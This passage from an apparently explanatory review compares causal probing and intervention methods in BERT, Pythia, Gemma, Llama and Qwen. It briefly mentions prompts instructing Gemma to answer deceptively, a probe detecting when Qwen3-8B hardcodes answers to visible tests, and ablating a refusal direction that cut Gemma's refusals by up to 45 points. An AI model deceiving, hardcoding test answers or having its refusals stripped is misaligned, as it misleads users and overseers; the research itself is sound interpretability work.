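C = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] · δ(P_after, uniform)

The factor in front of the distance makes the lowest possible score 0. For a feature with two values, the factor is 2. If the validation probe still gives plural a probability of 0.9 after a removal, the distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

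Selectivity measures how little the edit changed the validation probe's output for a different feature:

S = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

where m is the largest change possible from the starting point. For a feature with two values, m is the larger of the two original probabilities. If the output for "keys" moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), the distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A move to (1, 0) would also score 0.75, because making an encoding clearer counts as a disturbance too.

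Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either score is low. A completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.75 give a reliability of 0.82. An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero.

### Six methods in BERT's last layer

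Canby and colleagues compared two methods that remove a feature, INLP and RLACE, with four that switch its value. Of those four, only AlterRep is linear, while FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe. AutoAttack combines several adversarial attacks, including a version of PGD that adjusts its step size.

Every method has a setting that controls how strong the edit is. For the gradient methods, this is the limit ε, for which Canby and colleagues tried 29 values from 0.005 to 5. The table gives the scores at each method's most reliable setting. All the edits target the subject's number, so the scores don't measure whether BERT relies on the distracting noun.

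| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switch | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 | α = 0.1 |
| FGSM | Switch | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 | ε = 0.112 |
| AutoAttack | Switch | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 | ε = 0.112 |
| PGD | Switch | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 | ε = 0.112 |
| INLP | Remove | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 | 8 directions |
| RLACE | Remove | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 | 33 directions |

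FGSM and INLP have fairly similar reliability but opposite weaknesses. FGSM usually switches the subject's number but badly disturbs the other noun. For instance, a selectivity of 0.4 would mean that the probe's output for "keys" moved from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.32, 0.68), reversing its prediction. INLP disturbs the other noun much less but leaves most of the information about the subject's number readable.

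Researchers need to know an edit's selectivity when they find an effect and its completeness when they find none. Reliability alone does not give either figure.

AlterRep's perfect completeness is surprising at α = 0.1, which should make its edit almost identical to INLP's if both use the same directions. For the toy vector (2, 1), INLP lowers the probe's score from 2 to 0, and AlterRep with α = 0.1 lowers it to −0.2. Perhaps the implementation used direction vectors longer than 1, which would make the edit much larger than expected for this α.

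It is also odd that RLACE scores best when it removes 33 directions, since it is supposed to need very few. According to Canby and colleagues, its scores fluctuate once it removes many directions, so this peak may mean little. The standard errors are all below 0.002, but they reflect only the choice of test sentences, and retraining the probes could change the scores by more.

### Larger models and earlier layers

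The same experiment on GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia produced a different ranking. The table shows each method's highest reliability in the last layer. For the two largest models, Canby and colleagues ran only three methods, to save computing time.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
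| AlterRep | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

In the abstract they published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues write that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones. The exceptions are layers 10 to 12 of BERT, where AlterRep did best. The gradient methods were the most reliable in every other layer of BERT and in every layer of the other models. The CALM experiments on word relations therefore used FGSM in one of the few places where it does relatively badly, BERT's last layer.

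Canby and colleagues suggest that models may encode number nonlinearly in their middle layers. In Pythia-160M, the linear methods were more reliable in the first and last layers than in between. This would fit the theory, since the information a model needs for its output has to be linearly readable in the last layer. But in GPT-2, INLP and AlterRep became much less reliable in the last layer, which does not fit the theory.

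The comparison also does not isolate the effect of linearity. The nonlinear methods are all gradient attacks, which calculate a separate edit for each representation, while the linear methods use one fixed set of directions for all of them. A gradient attack on a linear probe would show how much of the nonlinear methods' advantage comes from the attack itself. Canby and colleagues checked whether their nonlinear validation probes had favoured the nonlinear methods. With linear validation probes, the ranking across layers was almost the same, although AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers shrank. Since a linear probe can detect the change that the gradient methods make, nonlinear encoding is probably not the whole reason for their advantage.

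### The effect on BERT's verbs

Before any edit, BERT chose the correct verb form in 98.62% of the test sentences. Canby and colleagues then passed the edited representations from the last layer directly to the part of BERT that predicts words. At high strengths, the switching methods eliminated nearly all of BERT's accuracy, while removal had a smaller effect. The researchers see a clear trend in which more complete edits change the output more, and they take this as support for their measure.

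The near-total loss is strong evidence that the switching edits changed something specific, since general damage would leave an accuracy of about 50%.

The difference between switching and removal is weaker evidence for the measure, because it would exist even if every method were perfect. A perfect switch should bring accuracy close to zero, whereas perfect removal should bring it only to about 50%, or to about 70% if BERT then always chose the singular form, since 69.8% of the subjects are singular. One would have to compare each method's drop in accuracy with the ideal drop, which is almost 99 points for switching and between 29 and 49 points for removal.

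The edits with the largest effects were not the most reliable. In Pythia-160M, raising ε beyond its most reliable value brought completeness close to 1 and lowered accuracy further, but made selectivity much worse. Choosing an edit's strength by its effect on the output would therefore produce an edit that also disturbs the other noun. Canby and colleagues recommend choosing the strength with validation probes instead, which is probably the study's most useful practical result.

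Even a clean switch in the last layer is little evidence of how BERT chooses the verb. BERT is right so often that the subject's number almost always matches the verb form it is about to produce. Probes on that layer may therefore detect the chosen verb form, and the edits may replace it without changing whatever BERT used to choose it. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that edits in earlier layers might have affected accuracy differently, and say they are studying the methods, not BERT's grammar.

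### Features with no "absent" value

Canby and colleagues also object to removal on conceptual grounds. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so a representation without grammatical number may not correspond to any possible input.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because a text can leave a feature's value unspecified even if the feature always has one. "The sheep [MASK] in the field" could describe one sheep or several, so both "is" and "are" are correct. BERT has presumably encountered many sentences like this, so its later layers may be able to handle a representation that indicates neither singular nor plural. One could test this by comparing the edited representations with those for "sheep", "deer" and "fish". If they are similar, removal produces representations like those BERT produces for ordinary text; otherwise, the worry that the edited representations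 are unnatural remains.

The low completeness of INLP and RLACE seems to be a more practical reason to avoid removal, but it is not conclusive, because completeness measures how confident the validation probe is, not whether it is right. INLP's score of 0.331 means that after the edit, the probe still gave one of the two numbers an average probability of about 0.83. A probe can be that confident even when the representation contains no information at all.

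Suppose a linear validation probe gives singular subjects an average score of −5 and plural subjects an average of +5, and 70% of subjects are singular. A removal method that moved every representation to the overall average would erase all information about number. The probe's score at that average would be 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 5 = −2, so it would assign singular a probability of 0.88 for every sentence. The method's completeness would be only 0.24, even though the erasure was perfect.

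A new probe trained on the edited representations could do no better than always guessing singular, which would show that nothing is left. INLP and RLACE are designed only to make new linear probes fail in this way, so part of their low score may also come from nonlinear traces that remain. When Canby and colleagues switched to linear validation probes, the completeness of both methods rose and their selectivity fell.

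Canby and colleagues have a good reason not to retrain the validation probes, because the model stays frozen during a causal probing experiment and its later layers cannot learn to interpret the edited representation either. If those layers process the edited representation as singular, the edit has in effect switched plural subjects to singular, and a researcher who thought it had removed grammatical number would misread the result. Completeness is low in this example because the edit leaves the frozen model favoring singular over plural.

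But the validation probe only approximates the model's later layers. It was trained on ordinary representations, which don't determine what it should predict for a representation unlike any of them, and the later layers may treat that representation differently. It would be safer to report results from both this fixed probe and one retrained on the edited representations. If the retrained probe can't recover the feature and the fixed probe favours no value, the removal has worked by both standards. If the retrained probe fails but the fixed probe confidently predicts one value, the information is gone, but the edit has probably pushed the model towards that value.

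The larger comparison also doesn't show that switching is generally better than removal. In every model except BERT, four of the five, the best linear removal method was more reliable than AlterRep, the linear switching method. The gradient methods did best overall, but Canby and colleagues used them only for switching, so part of their success may come from something other than switching itself.

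### What the scores can miss

Like any other probe, a validation probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. If a representation holds two copies of the subject's grammatical number, the editing probe and the validation probe may both detect the copy the model doesn't use. The edit then has perfect completeness but no effect on the verb, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the subject's number.

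A high completeness score may also be misleading for the gradient methods because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, adversarial changes that fool one classifier often fool others, even those with a different architecture or different training data. The validation probes in this experiment were trained on the same task as the intervention probes, using similar sentences, and most probes in both groups were small neural networks of the same kind. An edit could therefore change the output of both groups without giving the representation the properties of a real plural subject. A stricter check would compare the edited representations with those of matching sentences that have plural subjects.

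Selectivity can be misleading if the validation probe is poor. A probe that always gave the same output would give every edit a selectivity of 1, however much damage the edit did. The last-layer validation probe for the distracting noun's number was 94.4% accurate, compared with 81.5% for always guessing singular. If the probe tends to predict singular in unclear cases, the true damage to "keys" could be greater than the scores suggest.

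The scores also cover only two features with two values each. An edit might change the tense of the verb, its meaning or the topic of the sentence without affecting either score. BERT's accuracy would not reveal this, because the test compares only the probabilities of two forms of the same verb. Suppose an edit lowered the probability of "locks" from 0.20 to 0.0001 and that of "lock" from 0.01 to 0.0002. The test would count this as a successful switch, although BERT now assigns almost all of the probability to other words. Reporting the combined probability of the two forms before and after the edit would reveal at least this kind of damage.

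Canby and colleagues deliberately chose the simple setting and note that the same formulas work for more features and more values. But with several features, selectivity is an average, so adding features that an edit is unlikely to disturb would raise it and could hide serious damage to the one feature that competes with the target. In tests for spurious reliance, the selectivity for that competing feature matters far more than the average.

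### HDMI: following the model's own output

The editing probe is responsible for many of these problems, since it may learn the wrong feature or an encoding that the model does not use. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, from May 2026, proposes a method that does without it. Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI) uses the scores that a model calculates for each possible next word, known as logits, which softmax turns into probabilities. It starts from the difference between two of them:

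margin(h) = logit(target verb) − logit(original verb)

For a singular subject, the original verb might be "locks" and the target "lock". HDMI repeatedly moves the representation in the direction that increases the margin fastest:

h' = h + α∇margin(h)

In the last layer, each logit is the product of h with a fixed vector for that word, plus a constant. The gradient is therefore the vector for "lock" minus the vector for "locks". Suppose h is (2, 1), the vector for "locks" is (1, 0), the vector for "lock" is (0, 1), and the constants are zero. The logits are 2 and 1, so the margin is −1. A step with α = 1 adds (−1, 1) to h and gives (1, 2), which raises the margin to +1. The experiments used 30 such steps. By this formula, the last-layer edit is the same for every sentence with the same two verbs.

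Without the subtraction in the margin, HDMI's only objective would be to raise the target's logit, and it might raise the other logit even more. This would happen, for example, if the vector for "locks" pointed in the same direction as the vector for "lock" but was twice as long. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the subtraction reduced completeness from 0.941 to 0.741 and hardly changed selectivity.

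The table shows the results for the Wikipedia agreement sentences, measured with validation probes in the same way as before.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |
| FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 | 0.439 | 0.996 | 0.610 |
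| PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.609 |

HDMI was the most reliable method in both models, but its lead may depend on how well the other methods were set up. Canby and colleagues measured a reliability of at least 0.92 for FGSM in GPT-2 and all three of their Pythia models, higher than HDMI's score in either model here. Differences between the models could explain some of this gap, and the settings are another likely reason. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* lists ε values of 0.5, 1 and 10 for the gradient methods. An ε of 10 allows every number in the representation to change by up to 10, whereas the best value for BERT was 0.112.

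The selectivity scores are not directly comparable between the two studies either. The newer study adds a third value to the spurious feature, for sentences with no distracting noun. About 83% of Canby and colleagues' test sentences have no such noun. If a probe can easily detect this, its output may hardly change on these sentences, which would raise the average selectivity.

A second set of tests used CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that each differ in one grammatical feature. For example, "John walked because" should continue with "he" and "Jane walked because" with "she". The feature meant to stay the same was the type of the most recent preposition, such as "of" or "in". In several of the tests, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 in both models. The sentences in those tests were probably so similar that the type of preposition hardly varied and the probe could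 not detect damage. HDMI did not always do best where the scores varied. In one test on Llama, its selectivity was 0.465 and its reliability 0.635, compared with 0.958 for FGSM.

### Can an edit aimed at the answer test a feature?

In a normal causal probing experiment, researchers edit a feature and then observe the output. With HDMI, they instead choose the edit to produce a desired output. A change of verb therefore isn't evidence that the model uses the subject's number, since enough editing steps in the last layer will produce the target verb in any model.

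*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* evaluates HDMI only with validation probes, so its results measure changes in the encoded features. When HDMI pushes Llama towards "lock", the validation probe's prediction for the subject's number changes from singular to plural, while the output of the probe for the distracting noun changes much less.

This result can distinguish a model that matches its verb to the subject from one that matches it to the nearest noun. In the second model, the verb form in the last layer would match the nearest noun, so pushing the model towards the other verb should change the reading for that noun more than the reading for the subject. However, an experimenter could distinguish these models without any edit, by checking which verbs they choose when the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. In the last layer, HDMI therefore adds little information beyond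 the model's accuracy.

An example from the same paper shows how easy it is to misinterpret a change in the output. A variant of HDMI for editing text changed "took his own bag" to "took her own bag" in a sentence about a boy. The sentence still began with "the boy", but the next one began with "She". The paper takes this as a sign that the edit completely changed the encoded gender. But the text now contained the word "her", which alone could have led a language model to continue with "She".

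The main experiments edited only the last layer, but HDMI would be more informative in earlier layers, where the gradient passes back through the rest of the network and points towards whatever the later layers are most sensitive to. Suppose an edit in a middle layer switches the verb, and the validation probes show that the encoded number of "boy" has changed but that of "keys" has not. This would be some evidence that the model's choice of verb depends on the subject at that layer. If the number of "keys" changed instead, selectivity would be low, but the low score would reflect what the model relies on rather than a defect in the edit.

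Even in an earlier layer, the gradient might point in a direction along which the representations of real sentences never vary. The verb would then change without either noun's number changing, as in an adversarial attack. This would show a way to manipulate the model, but not how it normally produces a verb.

HDMI also cannot target a spurious feature. It switches the number of "boy" by using the two verb forms that go with a singular and a plural subject. It cannot switch the number of "keys" this way, because the correct verb is the same whether "keys" is singular or plural. To test whether a model relies on the number of "keys", a researcher still needs an edit defined by that number, which requires either a probe or a pair of sentences that differ only in that number.

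## Truth and entity knowledge in Gemma and Llama

For subject-verb agreement, grammar determines which feature a model ought to use. No such rule covers how a model should decide whether to call a statement true, or whether it knows enough about a film to answer a question. Researchers would still like to detect truth and knowledge internally, because a model's answers may be false. Two preprints from September and October 2026 tested whether directions that track truth and familiarity also affect what instruction-tuned models answer. (These models have had extra training in following requests.)

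### A truth probe divided into latents

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) began with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with nine billion parameters. Each prompt contained a factual claim, such as one about a city or an inventor, and an instruction to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. At layer 20, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Gemma did not always follow the instruction. In a sample of 800 statements, it answered "True" to 710 and was correct 40.3% of the time.

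To divide the probe's direction w into smaller parts, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rebuilds each representation as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

The autoencoder for layer 20 has 16,384 latents. Each latent has a direction dᵢ and an activity fᵢ on the current input. It contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's score, so w·dᵢ measures how closely dᵢ aligns with the probe.

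Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents twice, first by the size of w·dᵢ and then by how sensitive the output was to each latent. For sensitivity, they used the average size of the gradient of

M = logit(True) − logit(False)

with respect to fᵢ. Of the 100 latents most aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 to which the output was most sensitive. Chance would give fewer than one.

They then subtracted fᵢdᵢ for chosen latents and let the remaining layers run. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed Gemma's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random latents changed 1%. Gemma still answered "True" or "False" every time.

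The difference between shared and probe-only latents comes partly from how they were selected, because a latent could join the shared set only if the output was sensitive to it. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. The random control is also weak because most latents are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 random ones barely changes the representation.

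The table compares five sets of 16 latents, with results averaged over five runs.

| How the latents were chosen | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including activity | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| Alignment and sensitivity (shared set) | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Alignment only | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Sensitivity only | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| At random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

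Sensitivity alone works poorly because removing a latent changes M by roughly its gradient times its activity. Removing an inactive latent therefore has no effect, even if its gradient is steep.

The most effective set came from a procedure that selected latents to reproduce the probe's score, without considering Gemma's output. Removing those 16 latents changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, which changed 18.1%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the probe mostly detects information Gemma doesn't use. It shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which latents matter unless one also considers how active those latents are. Tiwari and colleagues also draw this narrower conclusion, although their paper's title is broader.

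Removing the shared latents made Gemma less truthful, and its accuracy fell to 33.0%. Of the 800 sampled answers, 90 changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Gemma had rarely answered "False" before, so few answers could change the other way. The drop in accuracy implies that about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. At least 70 of those must have been true statements that Gemma now called false. This would make sense if the latents encode truth and push the answer towards "True". But the instruction to deceive may already have brought true statements close to the point where the answer changes, in which case any push towards "False" would affect them first.

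Dividing a probe into latents works only if the autoencoder preserves the information the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a probe that detects when Qwen3-8B writes code that hardcodes the answers to visible tests. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's margin. Removing 50 latents reversed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the original representation.

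### Class-mean and logistic directions

Tiwari and colleagues left a logistic-regression probe out of their main analysis because its weights were unstable. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whatever penalty they put on large weights, but the latents with the largest weights changed. Almost none of the top 30 latents under the strongest penalty were in the unpenalised probe's top 30. Probes that detect a feature equally well can therefore lead to quite different edits.

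Mallen, Brumley and colleagues had earlier compared the edits directly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned 96 models based on Pythia, Llama-2 and Mistral to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, they trained the models to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high for "Bob" prompts. They then trained several kinds of probe for the answer and reflected the representation along each probe's direction, as Schiffman later did for agreement.

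In prompts with "Bob", reflecting along the difference between the class means affected the output far more than reflecting along a logistic-regression direction. The effects were small in middle layers and erratic in early ones. The two directions worked about equally well as probes. After training on easy "Alice" questions, both closed just under 70% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on hard "Bob" questions.

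For example, suppose the first number in a representation is z + n and the second is n, where z is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is noise that averages zero. Subtracting the second number from the first recovers z exactly, so logistic regression favours the direction (1, −1), while the class means differ only along (1, 0).

A true statement with n = 0.5 gives (1.5, 0.5). Reflecting this along (1, −1) gives (0.5, 1.5). The logistic probe now predicts "false", but later layers that read only the first number still receive a positive value. Reflecting along (1, 0) instead gives (−1.5, 0.5), which switches the sign both for layers that read the first number and for layers that subtract the second from the first. Mallen and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Nora Belrose that the class-mean direction is, in a certain sense, the best worst-case choice for additive edits.

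Emneby and colleagues later found that ridge regression guided edits in Llama-2 better than ordinary regression, which suggests the same conclusion. As the ridge penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the covariance between the representation and the label. For a feature with two values, this is the class-mean direction. But later tests of entity knowledge in Gemma and Llama showed that a class-mean direction can also fail.

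### Values that a latent takes on ordinary inputs

In 2025, Ferrando and colleagues identified two latents in Gemma 2 2B that track whether the model can recall facts about an entity, such as a film, song, city or basketball player. One is more active for known entities and the other for unknown ones. Steering the model by adding the unknown-entity latent's direction to its representation made it decline to answer.

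In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reproduced this effect in the instruction-tuned version of the model. They counted a response as an abstention if it gave no substantive answer, such as when the model said it did not know. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering raised abstentions from 33.0% to 79.0%.

However, the edit was large, about twice the length of the representation. In a second set of 400 questions, the latent's value at the last token of the entity's name had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7, while steering raises it to about 118. Che and Li therefore edited only that token and compared two values of the latent. At 15.5, close to the 95th percentile of ordinary values, abstentions rose from 37.0% to 38.5%, which is within the margin of error, and at 117.8 they rose to 49.0%.

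The known-entity latent had no more effect at ordinary values. Gemma answers questions about a video game more accurately when the prompt calls it "Battlefield Play4Free" rather than "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole representation at the edited layer and token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none of it. The representation there clearly holds useful information, but copying this latent alone does not transfer it.

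### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li extended the idea into three tests. Let c₀ be a question about a known entity and c₁ a matched question about an unknown one, with latent values Z₀ and Z₁. Y(c, Z) is the model's behaviour on question c when an edit sets the latent to Z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the unedited cases:

Δ = average of Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

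Installation copies the unknown entity's value into the known entity's question. Removal makes the opposite swap, so in this usage "removal" switches a value and does not erase it:

installation = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Downstream rescue begins with an edit in an earlier layer that changes both the latent and the behaviour. The experimenter leaves that edit in place, restores the latent's original value in a later layer, and measures how much of the behaviour returns:

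rescue = (Y after restoring − Y after the early edit) / (Y originally − Y after the early edit)

The same tests work for a representation's position along any direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li tested the direction between the class means of known and unknown entities. The model abstained on 30.0% of questions about known entities and 74.75% of questions about unknown ones, so Δ is 44.75 points. Installation raised abstentions on known entities to 70.0%, a score of 40/44.75 = 0.89. Removal lowered abstentions on unknown entities only to 71.75%, a score of 0.07. In the rescue test, the early edit lowered abstentions from 74.75% to 62.25%, and restoring the direction raised them to 65.5%, a score of 3.25/12.5 = 0.26.

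Installation tests whether the encoding is enough to produce the behaviour, while removal and rescue test whether the model depends on it. The table gives all scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Edited encoding | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | Not tested |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | Not tested |
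| Class-mean direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Class-mean direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| 147 agreement latents, Pythia-70M, decoder rule | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| 147 agreement latents, Pythia-70M, encoder rule | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) | 0.56 (0.47 to 0.65) |

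Che and Li conclude that the two entity latents carry only a small part of the contrast. With 148 pairs of questions, the intervals include both no effect and about a third of the contrast. The result is still far from what the steering experiment suggests.

The class-mean directions in Gemma and Llama have opposite strengths, possibly because the models combine several sources of information differently. If a model abstains when either of two encodings marks a name as unfamiliar, installing one is enough to make it abstain, but removing one has no effect because the other remains. This fits Llama's first two scores. If a model abstains only when both encodings mark the name as unfamiliar, removing one makes it answer, but installing one does not make it abstain. This fits Gemma, including its low rescue score, since restoring one encoding would not help if the early edit had changed both.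 Llama's low rescue score is harder to explain, because if one encoding were enough, restoring it should have brought back nearly all the abstentions.

The known and unknown entities in each pair also differ in more than familiarity. For example, the unknown one may have a longer name or come from another country. The class-mean direction may therefore include features that merely correlate with familiarity, just as a mixed probe for subject number includes the number of the nearest noun.

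The agreement latents in Pythia-70M scored high on all three tests. The tests used sentence openings such as "The nurse" and "The nurses", with nouns that had played no part in choosing the latents. The comparison with the entity latents is uneven, however, because the 147 agreement latents were chosen after earlier work had found that they affect agreement. Che and Li also edited them across all six of Pythia's layers, including the last, where the verb form is nearly settled. Each opening contains only one noun, so the scores cannot show whether Pythia would use the number of a distracting noun.

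### Two ways to write a value

The last two rows of the table differ only in how Che and Li changed the latents. An autoencoder reads a latent with one set of weights, its encoder, and writes it back with another, its decoder. The decoder rule adds the desired change in each latent along its decoder direction:

h' = h + Σ (desired value − current value) · d

Because the two sets of weights differ, the encoder may not output the desired values when given the edited vector. The encoder rule therefore searches for a change to h that makes the encoder output almost exactly those values.

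Suppose a latent's decoder direction is (1, 0), and its encoder computes 0.6a + 0.8b from a representation (a, b). To raise the latent by 1, the decoder rule adds (1, 0) to the representation, but this raises the encoder's output by only 0.6. Adding (0.6, 0.8) raises the output by exactly 1. However, if the model's next layer uses only the first number, this second edit raises that number by only 0.6, compared with 1 under the decoder rule.

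In Pythia, matching the encoder's readings more closely made the behaviour less realistic. Both rules produced the intended verb preference in about 99% of pairs, so counting only which verb the model preferred would have shown no difference between them. After a singular subject, the singular verb's logit should exceed the plural verb's by 4.10 on average. Installing the singular values in plural sentences gave a difference of 3.71 with the decoder rule but only 2.64 with the encoder rule.

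The effect of an edit also depends on how many tokens and layers it covers. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing the component along a class-mean direction that tracks refusal lowered refusals by 5 points when done at one token in one layer, and by 45 points when done at every token in every layer.

### Internal states that no prompt produces

A large edit can change behaviour through parts of the model that ordinary inputs never activate. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(s − 50) from the value s of the unknown-entity latent. The latent's highest value on Che and Li's 400 unedited questions was 31.7, so the result would be zero for all of them. Steering the latent to 118 would raise the result to 68, and the model might then abstain because of a computation that has no effect on its normal answers.

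Che and Li cite *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), by Aayush Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, for its finding that steering can produce representations that no prompt produces. A function from prompts to representations is surjective if every possible representation comes from some prompt. The finding alone is a weak objection to an experiment, because prompts are sequences of separate tokens and representations vary continuously, so even a tiny edit will usually land between the vectors that prompts produce. It matters more whether the later layers treat the edited vector differently from its natural neighbours.

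Keeping a value within its natural range reduces this risk but does not remove it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov, Lange and colleagues described an illusion that can occur when researchers patch only one direction of a representation. Suppose the first number in a representation is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. The second number is part of a dormant pathway, meaning that it is 0 for both kinds of subject but later layers would respond if it changed.

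The experimenter now copies the component along (1, 1) from the plural vector (1, 0) into the singular vector (−1, 0), which adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, which changes the output, so the experimenter concludes that the model uses the direction (1, 1) to encode grammatical number. Copying either coordinate separately would have had no effect. The combination (0, 1) is unnatural, but checking whether the copied component is in its natural range would not reveal this, because real plural subjects have that component.

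Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of the illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and correct. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. Che and Li defend their own tests on narrower grounds. The illusion arises inside feed-forward blocks, where some directions have no effect on what the block adds to the representation. Che and Li edit the representation between blocks, where Makelov and colleagues themselves consider the illusion less likely.

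Che and Li acknowledge that their edits can still create unnatural combinations. A dormant pathway could explain part of the result in Llama. Suppose the later layers in the example respond only to positive values of the second number. Copying the plural component into a singular vector makes that number 1 and changes the output, but the reverse edit makes it −1 and has no effect. Installation would then score high and removal low, as they did for Llama's familiarity direction.

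### A causal answer that the model encodes but does not give

An encoded feature can also have too little effect on the output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports such a case, using yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from the CLADDER dataset. In 80 prompts, the stated evidence contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The tested models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. Linear probes recovered the answer supported by the evidence with at least 96.9% accuracy, but the models' own answers were correct only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

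Ding and Zhang trained the probes on pairs of prompts, one about whether one thing causes another and one about the reverse. They concede that this label is partly confounded with the question's format, a problem that also affected the probes for types of reasoning. When they moved a probe for Qwen2.5-7B between five wordings of the same questions, its average accuracy fell to 67.2%, so it evidently relied partly on the wording.

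Changing the answer format gives separate evidence that the model has the information. Qwen2.5-7B answered one version of the ordinary yes-or-no question correctly 26.3% of the time, but when it had to choose between two arrows, one for each causal direction, it was right 98.8% of the time. The correct arrow seems always to have been option A, but a general preference for A is unlikely to explain the higher score, because the model chose A less than 40% of the time when A meant "Yes" and B meant "No".

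Ding and Zhang then tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the encoded causal direction. At layer 27, they found the direction along which the representations of paired prompts differed most and projected it out. They compared the model's next-word predictions for the two prompts using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Projecting out the direction reduced the divergence by 96.3%, while projecting out a random direction had no effect.

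They take this as evidence that the model uses the direction, but the test provides little evidence about causal reasoning. Layer 27 is the last layer, so its vector directly determines the next word. Removing the largest difference between two such vectors should make the predictions more alike, whether that difference encodes causation or word order. When LEACE instead removed the linearly readable information about the label, the divergence fell by only 21.6%, so much of what the projection removed may have been something other than information about the label.

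The swap test had no detectable effect. Ding and Zhang set the component along the same direction to its average value in prompts that agree with common sense, and accuracy went from 50.0% to 51.2%. This edit was very small, since the averages for the two groups of prompts were 26.25 and 24.09, about half a standard deviation apart. A larger edit, to two standard deviations above the commonsense average, also made little difference, raising the share of "Yes" answers from 67.5% to 71.3%. Ding and Zhang rightly describe the result as inconclusive, given the small sample.

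Copying whole representations had a larger effect. The researchers took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the last-layer representation of each with one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly. The model then answered 57.1% of the 42 correctly, compared with 31.0% when the replacement came from a random question. But after a replacement in the last layer, the model can only repeat the answer to the other question, so the 57.1% is how often that answer was also right for the original question. It does not show that the model had begun to use the evidence in the prompt.

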